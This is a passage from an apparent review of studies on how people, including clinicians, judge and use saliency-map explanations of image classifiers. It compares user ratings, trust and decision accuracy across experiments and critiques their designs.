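| Insertion | High: adding the top-ranked pixels to a blurred image quickly restores the class probability | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Deletion | Low: removing the top-ranked pixels quickly lowers the probability | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity | High: the probability rises in step with the map's values | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
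| Sparseness | Low, according to the paper: the map is concise | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Entropy | Low: a few pixels hold most of the map's total | 10.5 | 9.3 | 10.1 |
| Average sensitivity | Low: small changes to the image hardly change the map | 0.910 | 1.673 | 0.901 |
| Energy pointing game | High: most of the map's total lies inside a box around the object | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Although it had not helped people most, guided backpropagation scored highest on four of the seven ratings, compared with two for Grad-CAM and one for LIME.

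The metrics also gave conflicting results. Insertion, deletion and monotonicity are all supposed to measure faithfulness, but Grad-CAM scored best on insertion and guided backpropagation scored best on the other two. The sparseness result is odd, because Grad-CAM highlights large areas while guided backpropagation leaves most of the picture blank. If a higher value means a more concentrated map, as it does with the Gini index, guided backpropagation would lead on five scores.

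The researchers then checked whether participants estimated the network's accuracy better for classes whose maps had better scores. They did for deletion scores with guided backpropagation and LIME, and for energy pointing game scores with Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. Other scores showed the opposite pattern. With LIME, for example, participants' estimates were worse for classes with better insertion scores. With Grad-CAM and LIME, their estimates were better when the maps were more sensitive to small changes in the image, which developers normally consider a defect.

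These associations are weak evidence, because each rests on only 12 classes. The analysis accounted for some participants being better at estimating than others, but not for some classes being easier. If the network were very accurate on zebras, and zebra maps also fell inside the box, the energy pointing game would seem to predict good estimates even if nobody learned anything from the maps. The researchers ran 21 such tests, so some significant results could also be due to chance. Colin and colleagues had found that deletion predicted usefulness poorly. Together, the two studies give developers little reason to replace a user study with any of these scores.

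### Examples and altered X-rays

Lay users tend not to choose saliency maps when another kind of explanation is available. Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, collected 4,970 choices from 455 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The study covered images, text, sound and heartbeat recordings. For images, participants saw a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the network's label and two explanations, and picked the explanation they thought was better.

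Five of the six kinds of explanation marked parts of the photograph. One of these, Anchor, searches for a part that is enough for the network to give the same label. The sixth kind showed similar images from the training set, which the researchers found by comparing activations in the network's last convolutional layer.

| Explanation | Chosen when available |
|---|---|
| Similar training images | 89.6% |
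| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% |
| LIME | 47.7% |
| Gradient saliency maps | 39.4% |
| Anchor | 38.9% |
| SHAP | 33.7% |

The figure for Grad-CAM++ includes its comparisons with the training images, which nearly every method lost. If it won about a tenth of those, it won roughly 61% of its comparisons with the other four methods.

The preference for examples depended on the material. For short texts, people chose LIME's highlighted words 70.4% of the time and examples only 43.7%.

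Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest that people dislike maps that conflict with their own idea of what matters. A map may mark the sky to explain the label "airplane", but people want to see the airplane marked. If the network really relied on the sky, that map would be a useful warning, yet participants would still vote for another explanation. Explanations that show similar training images rarely cause this discomfort, because a ship next to three other ships looks convincing whatever the network used to recognise it. The researchers warn that their results show what appeals to non-experts and do not establish that any method is superior.

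*GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) combined ratings with a prediction task. Its network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays with 91.7% accuracy. An image generator produced counterfactual explanations, which are altered X-rays meant to make the network change its classification. For example, it might add cloudy patches to a healthy lung until the label changed to "pneumonia". The generator changed the label for 94.7% of the test images.

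The 118 participants, only eight of whom had any experience in health care, saw counterfactual images, LIME maps or LRP maps. They looked at 12 X-rays, moved a slider to blend in the explanation, and predicted the network's diagnosis. Afterwards they rated their satisfaction, their trust, their emotions and how confident they were that they could detect pneumonia with such explanations in future. Counterfactual images did significantly better than both kinds of saliency map on all four ratings and on participants' understanding of the network.

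Here the ratings and the measure of understanding favoured the same explanation, unlike in Kares and colleagues' experiment. The researchers had chosen the task partly because it suited counterfactuals. Pneumonia shows up as cloudiness, and a saliency map can mark the cloudy area but cannot show that cloudiness is what matters.

It is harder to tell whether the extra trust was warranted. Mertes and colleagues chose the 12 X-rays so that the network was wrong about six. After each prediction, participants learned the network's decision but not whether the patient had pneumonia, and most lacked the knowledge to judge for themselves. They could therefore come to understand the network better without knowing how often it was wrong. Clinicians could check the diagnoses, so their trust might follow a different pattern.

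### When highlights look wrong

Participants in the X-ray study could not check how often the network was right. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) used a task in which anyone could check this, and highlights still affected people's opinion of the system.

Sixty students reviewed 40 photographs of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated classifier, which was right 95% of the time for some students and 70% for others. One group saw only the labels. A second group also saw red boxes around distinctive features such as eyes, ears and snouts, and a third saw the labels with boxes around background or plain fur. The researchers drew the boxes by hand and revised them until people in a preliminary test clearly agreed on which ones made sense.

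Participants then looked at 50 new photographs, without labels or boxes, and said whether the system would classify each one correctly. The researchers used the share of photographs each person expected the system to classify correctly as an indirect measure of how accurate that person thought it was. Finally, participants estimated the system's accuracy directly.

People who saw meaningless boxes expected significantly more errors than the other two groups, although the system made equally many errors for all three. Their direct estimates of its accuracy were also significantly lower than those of people who saw no boxes. Meaningless boxes therefore reduced trust in the system, but meaningful boxes did not raise it above the level of labels alone. Without the group that saw only labels, the researchers could have reported that meaningful boxes increase trust. There were only about ten people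 for each combination of boxes and accuracy, so the study could have missed a small gain from meaningful boxes.

Nourani and colleagues point out that a highlight can be meaningless to people and still faithful to a network that uses the background. In that case, participants' lower estimates of accuracy would be wrong for the 40 photographs but perhaps reasonable for new ones, since a classifier that recognises dogs by the grass could fail on a dog indoors. The experiment cannot distinguish good judgement from dislike of odd-looking boxes, because the boxes did not come from a real network.

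### Higher trust in less accurate networks

People with experience in computer vision still prefer clean maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, the 65 graduate students rated plain-gradient maps for 20 images of clothes, animals and vehicles. Each image had three maps: one from a normally trained network, one from a network with adversarial training, and one from a network with both adversarial training and the smoothing filter. The students did not know which network each map came from. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and whether it made them trust the classification.

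| Network | Sufficient information | Trust | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 2.08 | 2.02 | 90.9% |
| Adversarial training | 2.99 | 3.08 | 80.5% |
| Adversarial training with filter | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.8% |

When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58% found the filtered network's map the easiest to understand, 27% chose the map from adversarial training alone and 15% chose the one from normal training. They said that the maps from normal training were too noisy and that those from the filtered network matched the object better.

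The students trusted the most accurate network least, though the two they preferred misclassified about twice as many ordinary images. The preferred networks were much harder to fool. On CIFAR-10 images deliberately altered to cause errors, they were right about 54% of the time, compared with 4.8% for the normally trained network. That would be a good reason to trust them more in a system that faces such attacks. But the students saw only each image and its map, and their comments were about noise and how well the maps fit the object.

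The trust question was also easy to misread. A student could trust the label "shirt" because the picture obviously showed a shirt, rather than because of the map. All three maps were shown for the same picture, so this cannot explain the differences between their ratings, but it makes the level of the ratings hard to interpret. Even the highest average was only slightly above the middle of the scale.

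### Whether sure answers are right

Confidence in one's own answer is easier to check than trust. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) measured confidence without asking for ratings. They asked 62 crowd workers whether faces looked angry or happy, and also allowed the answer "I don't know". They took people who chose an emotion more often to be more confident.

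Participants saw only the pixels that a saliency map ranked highest, starting with 5% of the image and increasing to 60%. The maps came from the plain gradient, LRP or guided backpropagation. When 6% to 15% of the pixels were visible, almost twice as many people were sure enough to name an emotion with guided backpropagation as with the plain gradient. They also gave more correct answers with guided backpropagation than with the other two methods, especially when about 15% was visible. At 60%, everyone recognised the emotion.

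Confidence and accuracy therefore rose together, but partly because of how the researchers scored answers. Accuracy was as low as 20% when few pixels were visible. Random guesses between two emotions would be right half the time, so "I don't know" must have counted as wrong. Anything that encouraged people to answer would therefore have raised their measured accuracy. The published averages do not show whether people who answered were right more often with guided backpropagation.

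The network misclassified about 41% of the faces, and for these, people who saw guided backpropagation masks tended to give the network's wrong answer more often. Biessmann and Refiano interpret this as a harmful side effect of intuitive explanations, which lead people to copy the network's mistakes. Part of the effect may again come from how answers were counted, because a person who answers "I don't know" cannot agree with the network. The visible pixels may also have made an angry face look happy.

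Biessmann and Refiano also gave the masked faces to the network, and none of the three methods consistently produced the highest accuracy. Sometimes the network was most accurate with the plain gradient, the method that left people least confident. As with the masked scenes in Müller's 2024 experiments, people may have recognised a mouth from crisp outlines that had little effect on the network's predictions.

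Confidence did not track accuracy in the caption test or in the 2020 study with cats and horses, but it did in an experiment on a different type of explanation. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two photographs would strongly activate one feature map in a network. To guide them, participants saw either real photographs that activated it strongly or artificial images that a computer had optimised to do so. They were right 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with artificial images. When they answered correctly, they were more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with artificial images. Participants disagreed widely about how easy the artificial images were to interpret, even though they did far better with them than by guessing.

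Participants in that experiment learned after each answer whether it was correct, while those in the caption test apparently did not. This feedback may explain part of the difference, since it gives people a chance to notice when they are wrong. The experiment also had only 10 people in this comparison.

### Why dislike matters

A saliency map can improve decisions only if people use it. Suppose one kind of map raises its users' accuracy by five percentage points but only 40% of people are willing to use it, while another raises accuracy by three points and 90% use it. Averaged over everyone, the first raises accuracy by 2 points and the second by 2.7. But the first would score higher in a laboratory test that requires every participant to use the map.

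Biessmann and Refiano describe algorithm aversion, in which people distrust a system even when they know it is more accurate than a human. Nourani and colleagues add that people may avoid an accurate system they do not trust, and that lost trust can be hard to regain. Many users value explanations for their own sake, as participants in the HIVE study did.

Ratings can therefore help explain why people might reject a tool. The developers learned something from the students' complaints about noise that an accuracy figure could not have shown, and Nourani and colleagues' results give a good reason to warn users before they see a map that highlights the background. But the more people like a map, the greater its effect, including the harm it does if it leads them to accept wrong labels. A rating is of little use until a performance test has shown that the map helps.

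Ratings are also only a rough substitute for a record of whether people use the explanations. Mertes and colleagues had a partial record, because their software logged whether participants moved the slider that revealed the explanation, and they used it to exclude people who had never looked. In a hospital or a factory, a developer would most need to know why those people didn't look.

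## What clinicians say about the maps and how their diagnoses change

Clinicians can compare a saliency map of a chest X-ray with their own reading of the X-ray, which most participants in the pneumonia study could not do. Clinicians usually rate such maps favourably, but in the more careful experiments the maps have added little to the accuracy they had already gained from the network's prediction.

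### A count of 51 studies

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-imaging networks. Of these, 37 used saliency maps or other methods that score the importance of parts of the input, including 20 that used Grad-CAM. Twenty-three of the 51 studies were published in 2025.

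The table shows how many studies found each kind of effect. It leaves out studies that addressed an outcome only indirectly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Usefulness in clinical work, mostly as rated | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnosis | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

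Safety here means that explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Only six studies tested this properly, and only two of them found a benefit. One showed clinicians similar past cases, and the other presented evidence for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues class both as example-based explanations, so the table contains no clear case of a saliency map improving safety.

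The table covers every type of explanation. The review's counts of study designs and its ratings for risk of bias each add up to 52 instead of 51. According to the review, 21 studies did not measure whether explanations changed clinicians' diagnoses, which leaves 30, but the row for diagnosis has 34. These discrepancies are too small to explain the contrast between ratings and safety, but they are a reason not to rely on exact percentages.

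The studies had a median of 10 evaluators, and only eight studies had a low risk of bias. The reviewers rated every study with fewer than 10 clinicians as high risk and required at least 20 for a low-risk rating.

The largest sample in the review by Ud Din and colleagues comes from the pneumonia study by Mertes and colleagues, in which only eight of the 118 participants had any experience in health care. Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge that these participants were not experts but still include them in their total of 861 clinicians. The other 50 studies average about 15 evaluators each. Ud Din and colleagues also treat the pneumonia study as their strongest evidence that example-based explanations work better than saliency maps, so that conclusion depends partly on people who could not have made the diagnosis themselves.

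An earlier review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024), was less favourable on trust. It found ten studies up to March 2023 that measured how explanations affected clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five, did not change in three, and rose or fell depending on the explanation in the other two. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias.

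### What clinicians like and dislike

Overall ratings can be favourable even when many individual answers are lukewarm. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues (2024) showed 26 clinicians, eight of them radiologists, Grad-CAM and LIME maps of chest images. The maps were made for two networks, one that detected pneumonia in X-rays and another that detected COVID-19 in CT scans. The clinicians answered an online questionnaire but made no diagnoses.

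Nineteen of the clinicians preferred Grad-CAM and six preferred LIME. The paper reports that 22 rated Grad-CAM's comprehensibility positively, but that includes scores of 3 on a five-point scale. Only nine gave Grad-CAM a 4 or 5, and six rated LIME that highly. Half of the clinicians said that Grad-CAM's colours made the scan harder to read, and some pointed out that colour-blind colleagues would struggle. One complained of "loss of focus on original image".

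Eleven of the 26 participants said the maps had increased their trust in AI diagnosis, 12 were unsure and three said their trust had not changed. Those who were unsure said the maps were inaccurate or not detailed enough, and some mentioned their own lack of knowledge about AI. Sixteen participants had never used an AI tool for medical images, and only four had heard of explainable AI. Their answers were therefore first impressions, which might change after a few weeks of use.

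Pathologists had a clearer preference. In *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025) asked 15 pathologists at one German hospital to compare five explanation methods on slides of prostate tissue. The network assigned Gleason grades, which describe how aggressive a prostate cancer looks under the microscope. Each pathologist reviewed one to five slides, for a total of 44 evaluations.

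Grad-CAM++ came first in 65.9% of the rankings. Grad-CAM most often came second, followed by Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, and the plain gradient most often came last. When asked whether the explanation was transparent and understandable, the pathologists gave Grad-CAM++ an average of 3.89 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the plain gradient and 3.14 for guided backpropagation. The crisp outlines of guided backpropagation may be less appealing on tissue, which is full of edges.

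The software showed each map in two versions, one for a single grade and one for all grades together. Grad-CAM's combined version was inverted and highlighted the wrong areas, but the pathologists still ranked the method second, above three others. Manz and colleagues see this high rank as a sign that pathologists like maps that mark broad regions. The pathologists mostly preferred the single-grade version, which was correct, so they may have based their ranking on it.

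The display also caused misunderstandings. Red marked the areas that most influenced the network's output, but pathologists were used to seeing red as a sign of malignancy. They also found it hard to tell the network's grading apart from the explanation of it.

In 27 of the 44 evaluations, the pathologists agreed that the explanations made the AI more trustworthy. But the researchers had chosen slides that the network graded accurately, so the result cannot show whether the pathologists would have trusted the network less when it was wrong. The votes for Grad-CAM++ have the same limitation, because participants voted on photographs that VGG-16 recognised well.

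A larger survey suggests that doctors sometimes prefer a map for superficial reasons. In *Visual explanations for polyp detection*, Hicks, Storås and colleagues (2024) showed 54 medical professionals from eight countries ten bowel images, each with a Grad-CAM map and a SHAP map. The network had to determine whether each image contained a polyp, a growth that can turn into cancer. When asked which explanation would be useful in practice, 30 participants chose Grad-CAM, three chose SHAP and 14 wanted both.

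However, the participants' agreement on which map was more helpful for each image was barely better than chance (0.049, where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement). Many praised Grad-CAM because it was pleasant to look at or because its red area covered the polyp. Several found SHAP's patches confusing. One participant wanted SHAP to use red for disease and green for healthy tissue, although its colours showed which areas supported or opposed the network's prediction. Hicks and colleagues warn that doctors who expect a map to mark the polyp may lose trust in a network when the map correctly shows that the network used something else.

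Others questioned whether they would have time for explanations. One participant wrote that doctors cannot stop to check an explanation during a colonoscopy, and another wanted explanations for research but not for clinical work.

In a 2025 study by Wysocki and colleagues, which Ud Din and colleagues rate as low risk, 27 ophthalmologists saw six kinds of output from an AI system for eye images and often overestimated how well they understood the output. Many of the positive results for understandability in the review come from clinicians' own ratings, so some may reflect the same overconfidence.

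In a 2024 study by Gulum and colleagues, ten radiologists rated saliency maps of prostate MRI scans poorly for trust, understandability and clinical usefulness, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. Ud Din and colleagues report that seven radiologists in another study responded well to explanations based on clinical concepts for the same kind of scan. Both studies were small and they differed in other ways, so the type of explanation may not be the only reason the radiologists responded differently.

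### Agreeing with the label but not with the map

Clinicians seem to trust a map more when it highlights the regions they would have marked themselves. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports that in 86.7% of expert evaluations, trust rose after the expert saw a Grad-CAM map. In 74.7% of cases, the map agreed strongly with the region the expert had identified.

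In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) measured this link between agreement and trust. Twelve reporting radiographers, whose extra training qualifies them to write diagnoses from X-rays, each looked at 18 examinations of arms, hands or shoulders. They first gave their own diagnosis, then gave another after seeing a Grad-CAM map of each X-ray, and finally saw the network's label, "pathology" or "no pathology".

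In 144 cases, a radiographer had found something abnormal and could compare its location with the map. The map matched completely in 32 of these cases (22.2%) and partly in 46 (31.9%). In the other 66 (45.8%), the map marked none of the areas the radiographer had identified. Yet the network's label agreed with the radiographers' majority verdict on 26 of the study's 30 examinations.

Several things could explain a correct label with a map that highlights the wrong place. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may have missed small fractures, as it missed small findings in the comparison with radiologists' outlines. The network may have used something other than the fracture. The radiographers may also have been wrong, since the study treated their majority verdict as the truth and had no independent diagnoses to check it against.

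The radiographers tended to trust the network more when they agreed with it. Trust had a correlation of 0.58 with agreement with the map and 0.37 with agreement with the label. This could limit how much maps help clinicians correct their mistakes, because clinicians may trust a network least when it shows them something they missed.

Trust also had no measurable connection with willingness to change a diagnosis. In 216 decisions, the radiographers said only twice that the network's feedback would change their minds, and 35 times that it might. These answers are self-reports, not a comparison of diagnoses made before and after seeing the map. The radiographers were also specialists judging X-rays in their own field, who had little reason to defer to the network.

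### What a map adds to a prediction

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, separated the effect of the map from that of the prediction in an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons. Each judged the grade of gliomas, a type of brain tumour, from 25 patient MRI scans, first unaided, then with the network's prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well.

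The last column assumes that every surgeon judged every scan, which gives 875 judgements for each kind of help.

| Help | Accuracy | Correct judgements out of 875 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | about 722 |
| Prediction | 87.7% | about 767 |
| Prediction and SmoothGrad map | 88.5% | about 774 |

The prediction added about 45 correct judgements and the map about seven more. The map's gain was not statistically significant, and some of it may have come from looking at the same scan again, since the map always came last. Ud Din and colleagues report that 31% of the changes surgeons made in response to the maps were wrong.

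The network's accuracy was 88.0%, so the surgeons with both kinds of help did about as well as the network alone. A careless choice of map is unlikely to explain the small gain, because Jin and Fatehi chose SmoothGrad from 16 methods by testing how faithful each method's maps were to the network. However, Colin and colleagues found that such faithfulness scores poorly predict whether a map helps people.

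Ud Din and colleagues cite the whole rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of a positive effect on diagnosis, although 5.2 of the 6 points came before anyone had seen a map. If they counted other studies in the same way, some of the 23 positive results for diagnosis may be due to the networks' predictions rather than the explanations.

Two other experiments in the review compared maps with predictions alone. Natali and colleagues (2023) gave 16 orthopaedists an AI system's predictions with and without coloured saliency maps, and the maps did not improve their accuracy. Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a system for diagnosing breast cancer. The simplest version showed only the system's output, and later versions added its confidence score and maps of the tumour's location. Clinicians were less accurate with the detailed explanations than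 with the simplest version and found them harder to understand, but their trust did not change.

Maps can lead doctors to see disease in healthy patients. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation* (Sayres et al., 2019), ten ophthalmologists graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. They graded some photographs without assistance, some with the network's predicted grades, and some with both the grades and an Integrated Gradients map.

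Working alone, the doctors detected 79.4% of the cases that were at least moderately severe. They detected 87.5% with the predicted grades and 88.7% with the map as well, so the prediction again accounted for most of the gain. But for patients without the disease, the doctors were less accurate with the grades and maps than alone. One possible reason is that a map can have bright spots even when the retina is healthy, and a doctor looking for damage may mistake one for a lesion.

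Ud Din and colleagues report that in a 2024 study by Famiglini and colleagues, 16 clinicians were more accurate with maps from a network's earlier layers than with maps from its later layers. This suggests that finer detail could help with some medical images, though the sample was small and the colours of the maps also mattered.

### When the network is wrong

Saliency maps could improve safety if doctors reject a prediction when the map highlights something irrelevant. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with deliberately biased networks. In their study, 457 clinicians in the United States read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, including their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be the cause.

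One biased network diagnosed pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or over. Its maps highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with pneumonia, which should have alerted the clinicians.

| Help | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Normal network, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Normal network, prediction and map | +4.4 |
| Biased network, prediction only | −11.3 |
| Biased network, prediction and map | −9.1 |

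The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without help. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy much more than normal predictions raised it, and the maps reduced this loss by only about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The true benefit could be somewhat larger, but the maps clearly did not protect most clinicians from the biased network. Lack of medical knowledge is an unlikely explanation, since the clinicians knew what pneumonia looks like, but they may not have known that a strange map is a reason to doubt the prediction.

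An experiment with mammograms gave a similar result. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists and found that heatmaps, with or without added numerical information, did not make them less likely to follow incorrect suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues left this study out of their totals because the researchers had designed the explanations by hand. This matters less for a test of overreliance than for a comparison of saliency methods, because the experiment tested how radiologists respond to a highlighted area beside a wrong suggestion.

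Doctors may not look closely enough at an explanation to notice a warning in it. In a 2024 eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues, also outside the review's totals, physicians did not pay more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe. Maps may be least effective as warnings when doctors most need them, because a doctor with no reason to suspect the advice has little reason to study the map.

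### Heatmaps in an emergency department

Clinicians in an experiment know that researchers are watching how they respond to the network, and in a hospital they also have patients waiting. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Carlile and colleagues (2020) gave emergency physicians at a Californian hospital system a network that marked likely pneumonia on chest X-rays. The physicians saw its heatmaps beside the ordinary X-rays during their normal work.

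Most physicians in this study of 45 found the tool easy to use, but it made no difference to most of their decisions. In the survey that Carlile and colleagues ran during the deployment, physicians reported in 20% of responses that the algorithm had affected a clinical decision. Ud Din and colleagues, who describe the study as the only real-time deployment in their review, therefore overstate the result somewhat when they say that the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

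Even the 20% cannot be attributed to the heatmap's explanation, because no group of physicians saw the network's conclusion without the heatmap. They may have reacted to the network's diagnosis of pneumonia rather than to the location the heatmap showed. The survey also recorded only what physicians said about their decisions, and did not establish whether any change was correct.

Another study in clinical use had a more positive result. According to Ud Din and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians at three medical centres made significantly better diagnoses when they used a network with Grad-CAM maps to grade narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound. The gradings alone could have produced this improvement.

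### From 96.7% to 99.9%

Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, report a much larger benefit from Grad-CAM. Three radiologists judged 912 lung CT images, first without maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about 25%. Nady, Salem and colleagues attribute both improvements to the maps.

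In numbers of images, each radiologist went from about 30 errors to about one. But there were no maps in the first reading and no reading with only the network's prediction, so the gain of 3.2 percentage points could have three sources:

$$99.9 - 96.7 = 3.2 = \text{second look} + \text{prediction} + \text{map}$$

The experiment measured only the combined gain of 3.2 points from the second look, the network's prediction and the map. The published figures fit equally well if the second look added 1.2 points, the prediction added 2 and the map added nothing, or if the map accounted for the whole gain.

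The radiologists had already seen all 912 images before reading them with the maps, and the second look could easily have helped. The paper mentions neither a waiting period between the readings nor a group that started with the maps. People also tend to read the same scans faster the second time, which could explain the shorter reading time.

The maps could also have helped by revealing the network's prediction, since a bright spot on a nodule suggests that the network has found cancer even if the screen does not show its label. In the paper's test, the network classified 905 of these 912 images correctly. A radiologist who worked out its answer from the map and copied it would have been right 99.2% of the time without using the map to understand the network.

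For the neurosurgeons, the map accounted for 0.8 of the 6 points gained, or about 13%. The same share of the radiologists' 3.2-point gain would be about 0.4 points, or four images per radiologist. This is only an illustration, because lung scans and brain tumours are different tasks, but the map's own contribution could be far smaller than the published gain.

The number of images also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 912 images came from 24 patients, with 38 images each, and every image from a patient with cancer counted as a cancer image. One radiologist made 30 errors at first, fewer than the number of images from one patient, so all of them could have come from a single difficult patient. Recognising that patient's scans the second time could have removed nearly all of the errors.

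To separate the three possible sources, the researchers would have needed four reading conditions. Each radiologist would first have read the images alone, then been randomly assigned to one of the other three conditions.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| First reading alone and second reading alone | Effect of a second look |
| Second reading alone and second reading with the prediction | Effect of the prediction |
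| Second reading with the prediction and second reading with the prediction and map | Effect of the map |

The study would also have needed more patients and radiologists. Accuracy started at 96.7%, which left little room for improvement, so harder scans would have shown any benefit of the maps more clearly.

Other studies with large gains may have the same weakness. Ud Din and colleagues mention two more in which clinicians were more accurate in a reading with explanations than in an earlier one without them. These studies had four and nine participants, and the reviewers rated both at high risk of bias.

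## Direct comparisons of experts and lay users

Saliency maps added little to the diagnoses of Jin and Fatehi's neurosurgeons, and little to the age estimates of Chu and colleagues' lay users. This doesn't mean that experts and lay users respond to maps in the same way, because the two experiments used different images, networks and tasks. To find out whether maps help experts more than lay users, researchers need four groups doing the same task, so that they can compare two benefits:

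$$(\text{experts with map} - \text{experts without}) - (\text{lay users with map} - \text{lay users without})$$

Few studies come close to comparing experts and lay users directly. Only ten of the 68 studies in Müller's review tested AI experts or domain experts at all. AI expertise and domain expertise should also help in different ways. Someone trained in AI knows what a saliency map can and cannot show, while someone who knows birds or X-rays can check whether the label is right.

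### Lay users who accept or reject labels

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 lay users and 11 AI experts whether ResNet-34 had labelled photographs correctly. All participants saw the photograph, the network's label and its confidence score. One group of lay users saw nothing else, and the others also saw one of four aids: a Grad-CAM saliency map, an extremal perturbation saliency map, a placebo map of the most eye-catching object, or the three training images of the predicted class most similar to the photograph.

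About half of the lay users judged ImageNet photographs, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. The researchers drew each person's 30 test images from a pool in which a third of the labels were correct, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third were mistakes the researchers had caused by slightly altering the pixels.

| Shown with the label and confidence score | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
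|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Placebo map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM made practically no difference, and the three kinds of map did not differ significantly. People who saw similar training images did significantly better than those who saw Grad-CAM or placebo maps. With dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate with similar images or extremal perturbation than with the confidence score alone.

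Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people could use the explanations on ImageNet because they knew most of the objects. Few of them could tell similar dog breeds apart. A map usually marked a large part of the dog's body without singling out a feature that identified the breed, and the similar images often showed a breed that looked almost the same as the right one. The task was so hard that every dog group scored below the roughly 67% that a participant would have scored by rejecting every label.

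The next table covers only the unaltered photographs and separates correct labels from wrong ones.

| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet: correct labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels accepted | Dogs: correct labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 85.6% | 39.2% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Extremal perturbation | 86.7% | 39.7% | 79.0% | 67.5% |
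| Placebo map | 83.8% | 39.6% | 71.2% | 53.8% |
| Similar training images | 89.3% | 36.7% | 79.6% | 67.0% |

On dog images, all three real explanations led people to accept more labels, both correct and wrong. On ImageNet, similar images were the only aid that led people to accept more correct labels and fewer wrong ones.

Accepting more labels improves accuracy when the network is usually right. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated how accurate people would be on the original collections, where wrong labels are much rarer. On ImageNet, a rule that accepted every label above a set confidence score was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people with maps did about 6 to 8 percentage points better than the rule. The improvement with the placebo map was within that range, so the gain may not have come from information about the network.

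On the original mix of dog photographs, the rule was right 81.1% of the time, and people who saw the confidence score or any kind of map did worse. People who saw similar images did best, at 82.9%, although this aid was among the worst on the harder mix.

The researchers also asked participants whether they already knew each class. With Grad-CAM, accuracy was 72.7% for familiar ImageNet classes and 72.2% for unfamiliar ones, and the gap was just as small for dogs. But self-reported familiarity is a poor measure of expertise, since a person can know what a beagle is and still confuse it with another hound.

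### Maps that mark the right place

Nguyen and colleagues checked whether people did better when a map marked the object more accurately. They used three scores: the pointing game, intersection over union, and a stricter version of it that counts a map as correct only if the overlap exceeds 0.5. The scores correlated with people's accuracy at 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and at −0.12 to 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dog images and for extremal perturbation on both image sets.

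These results agree with other evidence that automatic scores poorly predict how useful a map is, but they may understate the correlation between scores and usefulness. Only about two people judged each photograph with each kind of map, so the accuracy figure for a single photograph was very imprecise, which weakens any correlation. The analysis also covered only photographs with correct labels, so it could test whether well-placed maps help people accept a correct label, but not whether they help people notice a wrong one.

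### Eleven AI experts

The AI experts were doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. They judged ImageNet photographs, again 30 each. The five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the six who saw similar training images. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that similar images are significantly more useful to AI experts than Grad-CAM.

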